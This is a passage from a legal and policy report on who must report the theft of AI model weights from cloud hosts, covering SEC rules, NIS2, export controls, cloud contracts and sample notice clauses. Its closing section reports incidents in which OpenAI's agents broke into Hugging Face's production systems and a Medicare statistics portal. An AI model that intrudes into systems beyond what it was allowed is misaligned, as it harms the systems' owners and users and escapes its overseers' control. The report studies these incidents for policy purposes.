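Banks have been trying to get rid of Item 1.05. Five financial trade associations filed a petition in May 2025, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). They wrote to the SEC again on 10 April 2026, asking it to rescind the item or narrow it significantly (Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026). In July the SEC's agenda still included a project to "rationalize disclosure practices", according to LexBlog's *What's New on the SEC Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). The SEC had planned to propose changes in October, but companies' duties would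 not change until it adopted them, which is unlikely before the middle of 2027.

The SEC may also have become less willing to bring cases. In October 2024 it fined the email security company Mimecast $990,000, partly because Mimecast had not disclosed what kind of source code hackers had taken. In November 2025 it dropped its case against SolarWinds over cyber security disclosures, a decision that *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update* calls a significant retreat. Shareholders can still sue a company that misleads them, and they would have a strong argument against a developer whose weights were stolen in March but who told investors in May that such a theft "could" happen.

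### European rules for cloud providers

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires companies in important sectors to report significant cyber incidents to a national authority or response team. The directive covers cloud providers, data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems. A cloud provider based outside the EU that offers services there must appoint a representative in a member state, and then comes under that state's jurisdiction.

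Article 23 of the directive, as published by EUR-Lex, sets out the reporting steps:

1. The company sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and indicates whether it suspects a malicious act.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, with a first assessment of the severity and impact.
3. It sends a final report within one month of that notification. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead and completes the final report within a month of handling the incident.

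The authority can also request updates in between. The first two periods both start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that sends its early warning right at the deadline has 48 hours left for the notification.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines when a cloud provider is aware of an incident and when an incident is significant. A provider is aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that a significant incident has occurred. It must make that assessment promptly, even if the first hint comes from a customer or a journalist. An incident is significant if it meets any one of the regulation's listed criteria, and the list is meant to be exhaustive.

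#### Whose trade secrets?

Under one criterion, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of trade secrets. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Closed weights easily meet this definition.

However, Article 3(1)(b) of the regulation limits the criterion to trade secrets "of the relevant entity", meaning the company that has to report. If a host loses a developer's weights, the secret belongs to the developer. Among law firms' summaries of the criterion, A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity* includes this limit, while Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers Enters* refers only to the exfiltration of trade secrets.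 A host that relied on Hunton's summary would think that losing any customer's secrets met the criterion.

A regulator would have a weak argument for avoiding the limit by treating the host as the trade secret's holder. EU trade secrets law does call anyone who lawfully controls a secret its holder, and a host controls the file under its contract. But the regulation borrows that law's definition of a trade secret and not its definition of a holder, and a host that may use the weights only to run the owner's model has little real control over the secret.

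A developer that sells access to its own model over the internet may count as a cloud provider, because cloud computing under the directive includes software services. In that case, the stolen weights are the reporting company's own secret, so the criterion applies directly. A developer that only licenses weights to a host is much less likely to be covered.

#### Criteria that do cover the host

The host probably has to report anyway. Under Article 7(c), an incident at a cloud provider is significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality, integrity or authenticity of data "related to the provision of a cloud computing service". On a service like Bedrock, the host can't provide the model without the weights, so they are closely related to the service. The rule covers both copying and tampering, regardless of how many users are affected or who owns the data.

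The provision is harder to apply to a host that rents out bare machines. The developer's weights are then a customer's file, and the host could argue that the provision covers only data it uses to operate the service, such as passwords and settings. But customers pay a cloud company to store and process their files, so a theft of those files seems related to the service. The regulation's reference to "stored, transmitted or processed data" also supports the view that the provision covers customers' files.

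Article 7(d) covers non-malicious compromises, but only if they affect more than 5% of the service's users in the EU or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. A misconfiguration that exposed stock weights to outsiders would rarely affect that many users. If somebody then copied the file, Article 7(c) would apply, because the copying would probably be malicious.

An incident also counts as significant, and must be reported, if it could cause the host a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. The Commission counts investigators' and lawyers' fees, lost revenue and compensation to customers, but not regulators' fines or later security improvements. For example, suppose a host with €200 million in turnover spends €150,000 on forensic work and €100,000 on lawyers, and refunds a developer €300,000. Five percent of its turnover is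 €10 million, so the €500,000 limit applies, and the host must report its €550,000 loss. A large host that lost a leading model's weights would probably pass €500,000 in losses within weeks.

Under Article 8, a physical break-in, armed or not, is a significant incident for a data centre's operator if it compromises physical access to the data centre, even if the intruder takes no weights.

#### Does anyone tell the developer or the users?

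Under NIS2, a host must, where appropriate, notify the recipients of its services without undue delay if a significant incident is likely to harm the provision of those services. Copying weights leaves the service running, so a host can argue that it does not have to tell its customers. That argument is weaker if someone tampers with the weights, because users may then receive wrong or dangerous answers.

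A second duty requires the host to tell recipients who may be affected by a significant cyber threat what they can do to protect themselves and, where appropriate, to describe the threat itself. Agencies and firms that rely on a stolen model could limit what it may do, in case the thief finds ways past its safeguards. Whether that danger is significant enough to require a warning depends on how they use the model. The case for a warning is stronger for a firm that lets the model make payments than for one that uses it to summarise articles.

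A developer that rents the host's machines is a recipient of its services, but one that supplies weights for the host to sell is more naturally a supplier and may have no right to either notice, even though its weights were stolen. The national authority could still inform the public, or require the host to do so, if disclosure is in the public interest.

The pending Digital Omnibus would change how companies report cyber and data incidents, according to The Brussels Times. The Commission's original proposal would let them file reports under several EU laws through one portal. This would save work but would not by itself change which thefts must be reported.

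### Has the victim of a theft exported anything?

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the unpublished weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, with exceptions for companies based in close allies. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The announcement did not itself amend the regulation, so anyone who finds an entry for weights in the control list needs to check its current status.

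Without that control, the Export Administration Regulations, which govern commercial exports, treat most closed weights like other commercial software or technology. A company can normally send them to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, to blacklisted companies, or for certain military and weapons uses. Weights that reveal controlled technology, such as a restricted chip design, may need a licence. The government can also act on a single model, as it did with its June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Such a directive does not set a general rule for other developers, but a company that receives one has to check it for any duty to report a loss.

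The owner of a stolen file has not necessarily violated the export regulations, even if exporting the file requires a licence. Exporting means sending or transmitting an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. In a theft, the thief sends the file, so the developer and the host normally have not exported anything and have no violation of their own to disclose.

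A host that left the file in an open folder is in a weaker position than one whose defences an intruder broke. In 2016 the State Department, which runs the separate rules on arms exports, explained that potential access to controlled data is not a release. But if a foreign person does access the data, whoever provided the access counts as the exporter. Leaving a file in an open folder is closer to providing access than being hacked is.

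Section 764.5 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations encourages, but does not require, companies to disclose their violations of the commercial export rules. Disclosure can greatly reduce the penalty, and since 2024 a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation has counted against the company.

#### The mandatory notice in the arms rules

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover items on the US Munitions List and related software and technical data, also encourage voluntary disclosure of violations. Section 126.1(e)(2) of Title 22 makes disclosure mandatory when the destination is a country such as China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Anyone who knows, or has reason to know, of a proposed or actual export or transfer of controlled items or data to one of these countries without the required approval must immediately inform the State Department's Directorate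 of Defense Trade Controls.

This duty applies regardless of who made the transfer. If a Chinese intelligence officer copies controlled weights from a host and sends them to Beijing, the host has exported nothing, but it knows of an actual transfer. This reading fits the wording better than a narrower one, because "transfer" needs no buyer and the duty falls on any person with knowledge. A lawyer could still argue that the provision is aimed at business deals, since it also mentions sales and proposals. The host and the developer should each report once they have good reason to think the weights reached such a country. The regulation sets no deadline in hours.

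Stock weights are very unlikely to be on the Munitions List merely because the Defense Department uses the model, but weights built for a weapon system may well be on it. Whether the list covers weights fine-tuned on controlled technical data probably depends on what a holder could learn from them, as it does for controlled unclassified information.

### The Monday case

Suppose both companies have shares listed in the United States and the host also sells cloud services in Europe. The host saw the copying on Monday at 09:00 and confirmed it on Tuesday at 15:00. It told the developer on Thursday at 09:00.

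| Report | Start | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Host's early warning under NIS2 | Tuesday 15:00 | Wednesday 15:00 |
| Host's notification under NIS2 | Tuesday 15:00 | Friday 15:00 |
| Host's Form 8-K, if it finds the theft material on Wednesday | Wednesday | The following Tuesday |
| Developer's Form 8-K, if it finds the theft material on Friday | Friday | The following Thursday |

If Monday's evidence already gave the host reasonable certainty, its NIS2 deadlines would be Tuesday at 09:00 and Thursday at 09:00.

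The host could argue that it does not have to file the NIS2 reports because the thief took the file from a US government region with no European customers. The directive applies to companies that provide services or carry out activities in the EU, and its purpose is to protect those services. But Article 7(c) does not mention users in the EU, although the neighbouring provisions on limited availability and the number of users affected do. A cautious host would report, especially if the same staff and credentials control its European regions, because the intruder may then be able to reach those regions too.

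A developer that is itself a cloud provider in Europe would have until Friday at 09:00 to give its early warning and until Sunday at 09:00 to submit its notification. It might also have to tell investors about the theft of stock weights in Variants A and B. The stolen file is the same in both, and the customer's identity hardly affects its value. In Variant C, any duty to tell investors would depend on whether the thief took the whole model or only an adapter.

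Export law requires no notice in Variant A, unless a directive on that model does. In Variant B, the host has seen no sign that the intruder accessed prompts or outputs, but if its review later finds that controlled weapons drawings went to China along with the weights, it must tell the State Department immediately. In Variant C, the fine-tuned weights could trigger the same duty by themselves if they can reproduce such drawings. If the host traces the copy to a server in Shanghai on Wednesday, it would have reason to know of a transfer to China and should notify the State Department that day, without waiting to learn who controls the server.

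## What does the host have to tell the developer under their contract?

Most of the rules discussed so far require reports to a government. Data protection law makes a host tell the developer about stolen weights only if they contain personal data, so in many cases the developer depends on what the host promised in their contract. The large cloud companies promise to report incidents, but they wrote that promise for customers' data, and it doesn't cover weights in every arrangement. A developer with enough bargaining power can negotiate better terms.

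### What the standard terms promise

Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* requires Google to notify the customer "promptly and without undue delay" after becoming aware of a data incident. A data incident is a breach of Google's security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of "Customer Data", or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it, on systems Google controls. The addendum protects this data whether or not it is personal. Google's notice describes the incident, the customer's affected resources, and the steps Google has taken or recommends. Google can send what it knows and add the rest later.

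The words "Google's security" limit this promise. Customers are responsible for their own passwords and devices, so if a thief logs in with a password stolen from the developer, Google can argue that nobody breached its security and that it owes no notice. Google also has no duty to examine customer data to see which legal requirements apply, so it may report the loss of a large file without knowing that the file holds the developer's newest model.

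Microsoft's addendum covers a similar range of events. *What “72 Hours” Actually Commits Microsoft To* (Sharp, 2026) quotes its incident clause, which applies when Microsoft becomes aware of a breach of security that leads to loss, alteration, disclosure or access. The addendum applies to customer data as well as personal data (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's download page lists a new edition from November 2026, so a developer should check the clause in the edition that its contract incorporates.

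In its incident management guidance, Microsoft also commits to notifying affected customers within 72 hours of officially declaring a security incident. If its staff noticed a suspicious transfer on Monday and declared an incident on Wednesday, the notice would be due on Saturday. Microsoft's data breach guidance also allows for cases in which the company believes that notifying one customer would increase the risk to others. That could easily happen with weights, for instance if the thief used a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed elsewhere.

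Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* excluded AI services from the addendum if they ran in containers (self-contained software packages) on a customer's dedicated hardware. The customer is then in effect the host and would normally be the first to see a theft.

AWS makes the narrowest reporting promise of the three. In its general customer agreement, AWS agrees to take reasonable measures to help customers secure "Your Content", a broad term that would include a weight file. Its promise to report incidents is in a separate data processing addendum, which applies to "Customer Data", meaning the personal data that a customer uploads. The promise therefore covers a weight file only if the file contains personal data. AWS also distinguishes "Your Content" from "Customer Data" in its European contract.

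Law Insider's *Common use of Security Incident Clause in Contracts*, a collection of contract wording, reproduces an AWS clause under which the company notifies the customer "without undue delay after becoming aware". Under another AWS clause in the collection, the notice includes the information AWS can disclose, subject to restrictions such as confidentiality. Public buyers get much the same structure, in that the terms AWS (2024) offered to British public bodies attach a data processing addendum to the general agreement.

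| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protected | Personal data that the customer uploads | Customer data and personal data | Customer data |
| Promised speed | Without undue delay after becoming aware | Within 72 hours of declaring an incident | Promptly and without undue delay after becoming aware |
| A limit that matters for weights | Weights without personal data fall outside | Microsoft decides when to declare an incident | Theft with the developer's own password may fall outside |

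None of the three clearly covers a suspected incident. If a host finds weights open to the internet but has no logs to show whether anyone took them, it could decide that it has no incident to report.

### When are weights "customer data"?

A developer that rents storage and uploads its weights is the customer, and the weights are data it supplied. An older edition of Google's *Data Processing and Security Terms (Customers)* defined customer data as data provided by or on behalf of the customer through the services, which easily covers uploaded weights. To get a notice under AWS's addendum, the developer would have to argue that its weights contain personal data, a point on which the European Data Protection Board and Hamburg's regulator disagree. A developer that has told regulators its model is anonymous can hardly argue the opposite to AWS.

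When the host offers the model in its own catalogue, the customer is instead the agency or firm that sends prompts, and the customer data is whatever that customer supplies. The developer is a supplier that has licensed its weights to the host. On a service like Amazon Bedrock, the account that holds the weights belongs to the host. Under the standard addendum, the host therefore promises the developer nothing about that copy, even if the developer rents other machines from the host under the same addendum. The host doesn't promise the customer any notice about the unmodified weights either.

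Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). For copies that a host sells this way, the developer has to rely on the licence. A licence for closed weights would normally require the host to keep them confidential, but that duty doesn't always include a duty to report a breach of confidentiality.

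Fine-tuned weights may contain customer data. The records that an agency uploads for training are customer data under any of these definitions, at least if they are personal. If the fine-tuned model can reproduce them, whoever copied the weights has obtained customer data, and the host should notify the agency as its customer. The developer of the underlying model may hear nothing.

### Two negotiated contracts

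Leading developers negotiate their own hosting terms, and few of those terms are public. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The 33 exhibits that came with the company's October filing include financing agreements, office leases and a chip lease, with large parts blacked out, but no cloud hosting agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). So the exhibits don't show how quickly any of the three hosts must tell Anthropic about stolen weights.

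Little is public about Anthropic's other hosting deals either. In April 2026 it agreed to use data centres run by the cloud company CoreWeave, but the companies declined to give precise financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). Anthropic also has a deal with SpaceX, which costs $1.25 billion a month and lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX trains its own Grok model at one of the two sites that Anthropic uses, the filing adds. A developer whose host is also a competitor needs to know which of the host's staff will investigate a theft of its weights.

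Two of CoreWeave's contracts are public, with redactions. The first is its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, under which OpenAI rents bare machines. A security incident occurs, "irrespective of cause", when an unauthorised party gains access to the other side's confidential information, or when someone loses or discloses it. The only exception is a loss that the information's owner caused by breaking the agreement. A security incident also occurs when an intruder enters a subcontractor's facility associated with OpenAI's confidential information, even if the intruder takes nothing. Both parts of this definition are broader than Google's, which requires a breach of the host's own security.

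OpenAI has the better argument that its weights are "confidential information", although the definition doesn't say so explicitly. The definition covers material that one company discloses to the other, or that the other obtains by inspection or observation. CoreWeave could argue that OpenAI discloses nothing to it by storing files on machines whose contents CoreWeave may not look at. The agreement also has a separate term, "Processed Customer Data", for files in OpenAI's environment, and the definition of a security incident doesn't use it. But the section on damages refers to an unauthorised disclosure of Processed Customer Data caused by CoreWeave's breach of its confidentiality duties, which would make no sense if those duties never applied to such files.

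The definition of a security incident in CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta expressly includes unauthorised access to Processed Customer Data, a term that covers any file Meta stores in the service.

| | OpenAI's contract | Meta's contract |
|---|---|---|
| When CoreWeave must give notice | Without undue delay after becoming aware, with further words redacted | Immediately after discovery, with the outer limit redacted |
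| Who receives it | The account holder's email address, with a redacted second recipient | A redacted recipient |
| Evidence | CoreWeave preserves all related records and other evidence | CoreWeave supplies the information Meta needs for its data protection duties |
| Telling outsiders | General confidentiality terms, with an exception for disclosures the law requires | Meta must approve first, unless the law requires disclosure |

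The redactions hide the details a developer would most like to copy. CoreWeave also published the OpenAI contract without its listed exhibit of security standards, which may contain more detail on incidents. The limits on each side's liability are also redacted, but the contract exempts breaches of confidentiality from the main limit. It also counts the cost of notifying government agencies as direct damages, which makes that cost easier to recover.

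### A clause for exposed weights

A developer can avoid most of these doubts with a clause that explicitly covers model weights. The sample wording below was written for this report, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to the deal.

The clause first has to identify the asset.

> "Protected Weights" means every copy of the Developer's model parameters on systems that the Host or its subcontractors control, including fine-tuned versions, adapters, unfinished versions and backups, whoever uploaded them and whether or not they contain personal data.

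Without this definition, the developer has to rely on the term "customer data", which has the difficulties described above. The clause would probably not cover a catalogue copy, and it might not cover a backup that the host made for its own convenience. If an agency owns a fine-tuned version, the agency should also receive the notice.

The event should include access and reasonable suspicion.

> "Exposure" means that an unauthorised person has copied, read or altered Protected Weights, or could have done so because of an intrusion, a misconfiguration or stolen credentials, whatever the cause. It includes an event that the Host reasonably suspects. It excludes a failed attempt that gave nobody access.

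If hosts had to report only confirmed copying, a host with poor logs would seldom have to report, because it could seldom confirm that copying had occurred. Hosts will object that they see suspicious activity all day. The last sentence partly answers this by excluding blocked attempts, and the word "reasonably" excludes alarms that staff can explain within minutes. The mention of stolen credentials closes the gap in Google's terms.

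Next comes the time limit, which is of little use unless the clause fixes its starting point.

> The Host shall notify the Developer within 24 hours after its own or a subcontractor's security staff first suspect an Exposure. The Host shall not wait for confirmation or a formal declaration. A notice is not an admission of fault.

In the Monday case, the host would have to notify the developer by Tuesday at 09:00, six hours before it confirmed the copy. If the contract instead allowed 72 hours from confirmation, the host could wait until Friday at 15:00. The sentence about fault copies an idea from the Google and OpenAI terms. Developers should accept it because a host has a reason to delay if it fears that an early notice will count against it in court.

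The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it.

> The Host shall telephone the Developer's security duty officer and email the security address in Schedule 1. It shall keep calling until a member of the Developer's security staff acknowledges the notice.

Under many contracts, the host sends notices to whoever opened the account. That person may work in purchasing or may have left the company, and a developer that only licenses weights may have no account with the host. Under CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, an email from CoreWeave counts as received 24 hours after CoreWeave sends it, even if nobody has opened it. Fein and colleagues recommend rehearsing incident plans in tabletop exercises, which would also be an easy way to check whether the contact telephone number still works.

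The developer then needs evidence, because it can't see the host's storage records.

> Within 24 hours after the notice, the Host shall give the Developer all storage, network and administrator logs that concern the Protected Weights. It shall let the Developer's investigator examine copies of affected systems under supervision. The Host may remove other customers' data.

If the host promises only to "cooperate", the two companies may spend the first week arguing about what that means. AWS's standard wording would let it withhold information on confidentiality grounds. That concern is real on shared machines, so the sample lets the host remove other customers' data. The developer would use the logs to find out which file left and when.

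Evidence may disappear before anyone asks for it.

> From the first suspicion, the Host shall preserve those logs and complete copies of affected systems for two years. This duty overrides any duty to delete. The Host shall encrypt any Protected Weights in the preserved material.

The second sentence is needed because duties to preserve evidence and delete files can conflict. OpenAI's contract requires CoreWeave to preserve evidence after an incident, but also to follow a "zero retention policy" for OpenAI's files. A copy of a compromised machine may contain those files, so an engineer following the deletion rule could destroy evidence investigators need. A two-year preservation period would match the one in CISA's proposed rule for critical infrastructure, though CISA's period could end later.

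First reports about weights are often incomplete, and some are wrong.

> The Host shall update the Developer every 24 hours until the investigation ends, and immediately if it learns that an earlier statement was wrong.

Notion did not learn for four days that its first understanding of the Fireworks AI theft was wrong. If a contract does not require the host to correct what it has told the developer, the developer could rely on the host's first account in its own reports to regulators and investors.

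The host may also depend on other companies, as Fireworks did.

> The Host shall place these duties on every subcontractor that can reach Protected Weights, and shall require each to notify the Host within 12 hours of first suspecting an Exposure. The Host is liable for a subcontractor's failure to do so.

The host's 24 hours start when the subcontractor suspects an exposure, so the 12-hour limit on the subcontractor leaves the host 12 hours to tell the developer. Without that limit, the subcontractor could take a week to tell the host and break no promise to the developer. The published contracts address part of this problem. CoreWeave needs OpenAI's approval to use subcontractors for core work, and it is responsible for their conduct as if it were its own. AWS requires its service providers to follow security rules that cover customers' information as well as AWS's.

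The list of companies can also change quickly. In May 2026, Microsoft cut from six months to 30 days the notice it gives before a new AI subprocessor (an outside company that handles customers' data) gains access, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). A developer that audits each new company before it can access the weights would have to finish the audit within those 30 days.

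The last term deals with governments. A government customer may not want the host to discuss an intrusion on its systems, and a developer may not want the host to discuss it with a government.

> If a law or a government customer's contract restricts what the Host may disclose, the Host shall still tell the Developer on time which Protected Weights an Exposure affects, unless the law or that contract forbids even this. The Host shall promptly ask permission to disclose the rest. Nothing in this agreement delays or prevents a report that the Host owes to a government.

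If the clause ignored such restrictions, the host would have to break one of its two contracts, probably the one with the developer. An agency that would not accept a full account may accept a short notice that names the file but leaves out the customer, the region and the method of attack. The developer could still use this notice to check its other hosts and prepare its own reports. A customer contract could forbid even this notice, so the developer should also ask the host not to accept such a contract for systems that hold its weights, or at least to disclose beforehand that it has.

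The final sentence allows the host to make its reports under the defence clauses and FedRAMP. Meta's contract requires CoreWeave to get Meta's approval before telling any third party about an incident, unless the law requires the disclosure. A reporting duty that exists only in a host's contract with another customer might not count as a legal requirement, so it is safer to mention such a duty.

### What a slow notice does to the developer's deadlines

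Suppose the developer must report a theft to a regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, and the contract gives the host 72 hours to tell the developer. If the law treats the host's discovery as the developer's, the host can use up the developer's whole reporting period. If the period starts only when the developer itself learns of the theft, a slow host doesn't shorten that period, but the regulator hears later.

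The table applies both readings to the Monday case under four possible contract terms. Under each term, the host waits as long as the contract allows before telling the developer.

| Host's promise | Developer hears | Report due if the developer's own knowledge counts | Time left if the host's first sight counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours from first suspicion | Monday 13:00 | Thursday 13:00 | 68 hours |
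| 24 hours from first suspicion | Tuesday 09:00 | Friday 09:00 | 48 hours |
| 72 hours from first suspicion | Thursday 09:00 | Sunday 09:00 | None |
| 72 hours from confirmation | Friday 15:00 | The following Monday 15:00 | None, and the report is already 30 hours late |

Under most of the rules covered in earlier sections, including the GDPR, CISA's proposed rule, the SEC's rule and the European Code of Practice, the reporting period starts when the developer itself learns of the incident or reaches a conclusion about it.

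The defence safeguarding clause is the main source of doubt, because it does not specify whether a prime contractor is treated as having discovered an incident once its subcontractor knows of it. The law often treats what an agent knows as known to the company it acts for. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave describes the two companies as independent contractors and not each other's agents, which would help a developer argue that the host's knowledge was not its own. But the Defense Department is not a party to that contract and does not have to accept that description. A developer that sells to the department should ask its host to report incidents within 24 hours or less, so that it can meet the department's deadline even if the time runs from when the host finds out.

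A developer can also set itself a stricter deadline by contract. If it has promised a bank that it will report any theft of the model within 48 hours of the theft, the 48 hours run even if nobody has noticed the theft. The developer cannot keep that promise if the host takes 72 hours to report the theft to it. The developer should either have the bank's period start when the developer learns of the theft or get the host to agree to a shorter deadline.

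A notice may count as received at a different time from when the developer learns of the theft, which can confuse matters further. Suppose CoreWeave emailed OpenAI about the theft on Thursday at 09:00 and OpenAI's security team read the message at once. The contract would treat the email as received on Friday at 09:00, but a legal deadline based on knowledge would start on Thursday. If nobody read the email until Monday, OpenAI could say that it did not know before then, though a regulator might reasonably reply that OpenAI should have been monitoring the mailbox.

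These problems get worse as the chain of companies gets longer. If a subcontractor, a host and a developer each take the full 72 hours they are allowed to pass on a report, an intrusion that the subcontractor notices on Monday at 09:00 reaches the agency on Wednesday of the following week. The mandatory flow-down in the defence clauses and the one GSA has proposed do little to shorten this delay, because they are designed to get reports to the government, not to the owner of the weights.

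### What the developer owes the host and the customers

The developer also has to notify the host, since the first sign of a theft may appear on the developer's side. If a thief uses an engineer's stolen password to copy weights from the host, the host's logs may show only an ordinary login. Once the developer reports the theft, the host can close the account and look for the same intruder elsewhere.

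Both standard and negotiated terms can require the customer to notify the host. Google's terms for US government buyers require the customer to notify Google promptly of any unauthorised use of the services that it becomes aware of. Meta must tell CoreWeave immediately about unauthorised access to its account. OpenAI must use commercially reasonable efforts to notify CoreWeave as promptly as practicable, and within 72 hours, of an incident that affects CoreWeave's services, systems or confidential information. CoreWeave pays OpenAI's costs of helping with the investigation unless OpenAI's own security failure caused the incident.

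These duties protect the host's systems, so they leave out a theft of the same weights from somewhere else. If someone copied a model from OpenAI's offices, the incident might not affect CoreWeave at all, and OpenAI would not have to mention it under this provision. Yet the host would want to know, because the stolen copy puts the running service at risk too. A developer that keeps one model with several hosts faces the same question whenever one of them loses it. A short addition would cover both cases:

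> The Developer shall notify the Host within 24 hours after it suspects that an unauthorised person has obtained its credentials for the Host's systems, or has copied, from any location, weights that the Host also stores.

The developer may resist the second half, because it would have to tell one cloud company about a rival's security failure, but it could meet the duty without naming the other host.

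Who can tell customers about a theft of model weights depends on who sold them the service. A developer that rents machines and sells access directly has a contract with each customer and can promise notice there. When the host sells the model from its catalogue, the developer may not know who the customers are, so the host has to pass on the warning. The host's standard promise to those customers covers the data they supplied, which a theft of stock weights doesn't affect. An agency that wants to hear about such a theft should therefore name the model's weights in its own contract with the host.

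A developer might fine-tune a model for a third party, as when a consultancy uses Google's machines to train a model on a hospital's patient records. If the consultancy handles the personal data on the hospital's behalf, Google's addendum requires it to forward Google's incident notices to the hospital promptly and without undue delay. That duty applies only once Google has sent a notice, so if the consultancy discovers the theft itself, the hospital has to rely on data protection law and its own contract with the consultancy.

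## Does voluntary notice fill the gap, and should the law require more?

When no law or contract requires notice of stolen weights, the company that knows about the theft decides whether to tell anyone. Four incidents since 2023 give some idea of how AI companies behave when the duty is absent or unclear, although only one involved weights.

### What companies did

Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from a staff discussion forum. OpenAI told its employees and board that April, but not the FBI or the public. The New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024, reported that executives kept quiet because the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI kept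 its models, but executives who applied the same reasoning to a theft of stock weights would keep quiet about that too, because stock weights aren't customer data either.

Hugging Face, the model host that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, was much quicker to give notice. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Hugging Face published a statement on 16 July, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. It did not yet know which model had driven the attack.

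OpenAI supplied that fact five days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first security alert to 19 July and the link to Hugging Face to 20 July. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and, on 21 July, disclosed its own part in the incident. Hugging Face's statement had been public for four days when OpenAI made the connection, and probably helped OpenAI make it. Both companies' accounts describe stolen credentials and test data, not stolen weights.

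The details took longer to come out. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI had given no date for releasing it. By 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post, as a later Fortune (2026) article noted. OpenAI's full technical report came out on 26 August, together with an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. These documents went far beyond the short summary that the state AI laws require, but OpenAI chose the date and the contents.

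OpenAI also caused the third incident. On 19 June 2026, one of its agents, which had been researching medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past activity. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for tips from the public. Staff read the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

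The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) was published. OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October it admitted to Australian lawmakers that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The agent read program files and settings on the portal, but no model weights were at stake.

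The clearest public case of outsiders reaching hosted weights in 2025 or 2026 is the pair of intrusions at Fireworks AI in October 2026, described in the first section. There may have been other cases that were not made public, because a host not covered by the defence or European rules could often legally keep a theft secret.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | First private notice | Public disclosure | Weights taken or reached |
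|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messaging system | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | To staff and the board, April 2023 | July 2024, by a newspaper | No |
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 19 July | From OpenAI to Hugging Face, 20 or 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | None reported |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | No |
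| Fireworks AI | October 2026, twice | 6 and 24 October | To Notion, 2 November | 9 October, with the weights disclosed about a month later | Unfinished weights of a few customers |

Voluntary notice worked best when the company that knew of the intrusion was also its victim and its users could protect themselves by acting quickly. It worked worst in the Medicare case, where OpenAI knew of the intrusion and the agency didn't. A developer whose weights are on someone else's machines may likewise not learn of an intrusion unless the host reports it.

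A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and the deadline would not have affected those. A 72-hour rule would have cut the remaining 29 days to three.

### Voluntary channels

A company with no duty to report a theft can still report it to CISA. The agency launched a new online form on 9 November 2026, on which organisations state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider (Mascellino). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Other organisations can request protection under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program for what they submit.

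That programme rests on a 2002 law that exempts qualifying information from public records requests and restricts its use in civil lawsuits. The company must request the protection when it submits the information, which must concern the security of critical infrastructure. A host could easily show that connection for a government cloud region, but less easily for a start-up's research machines.

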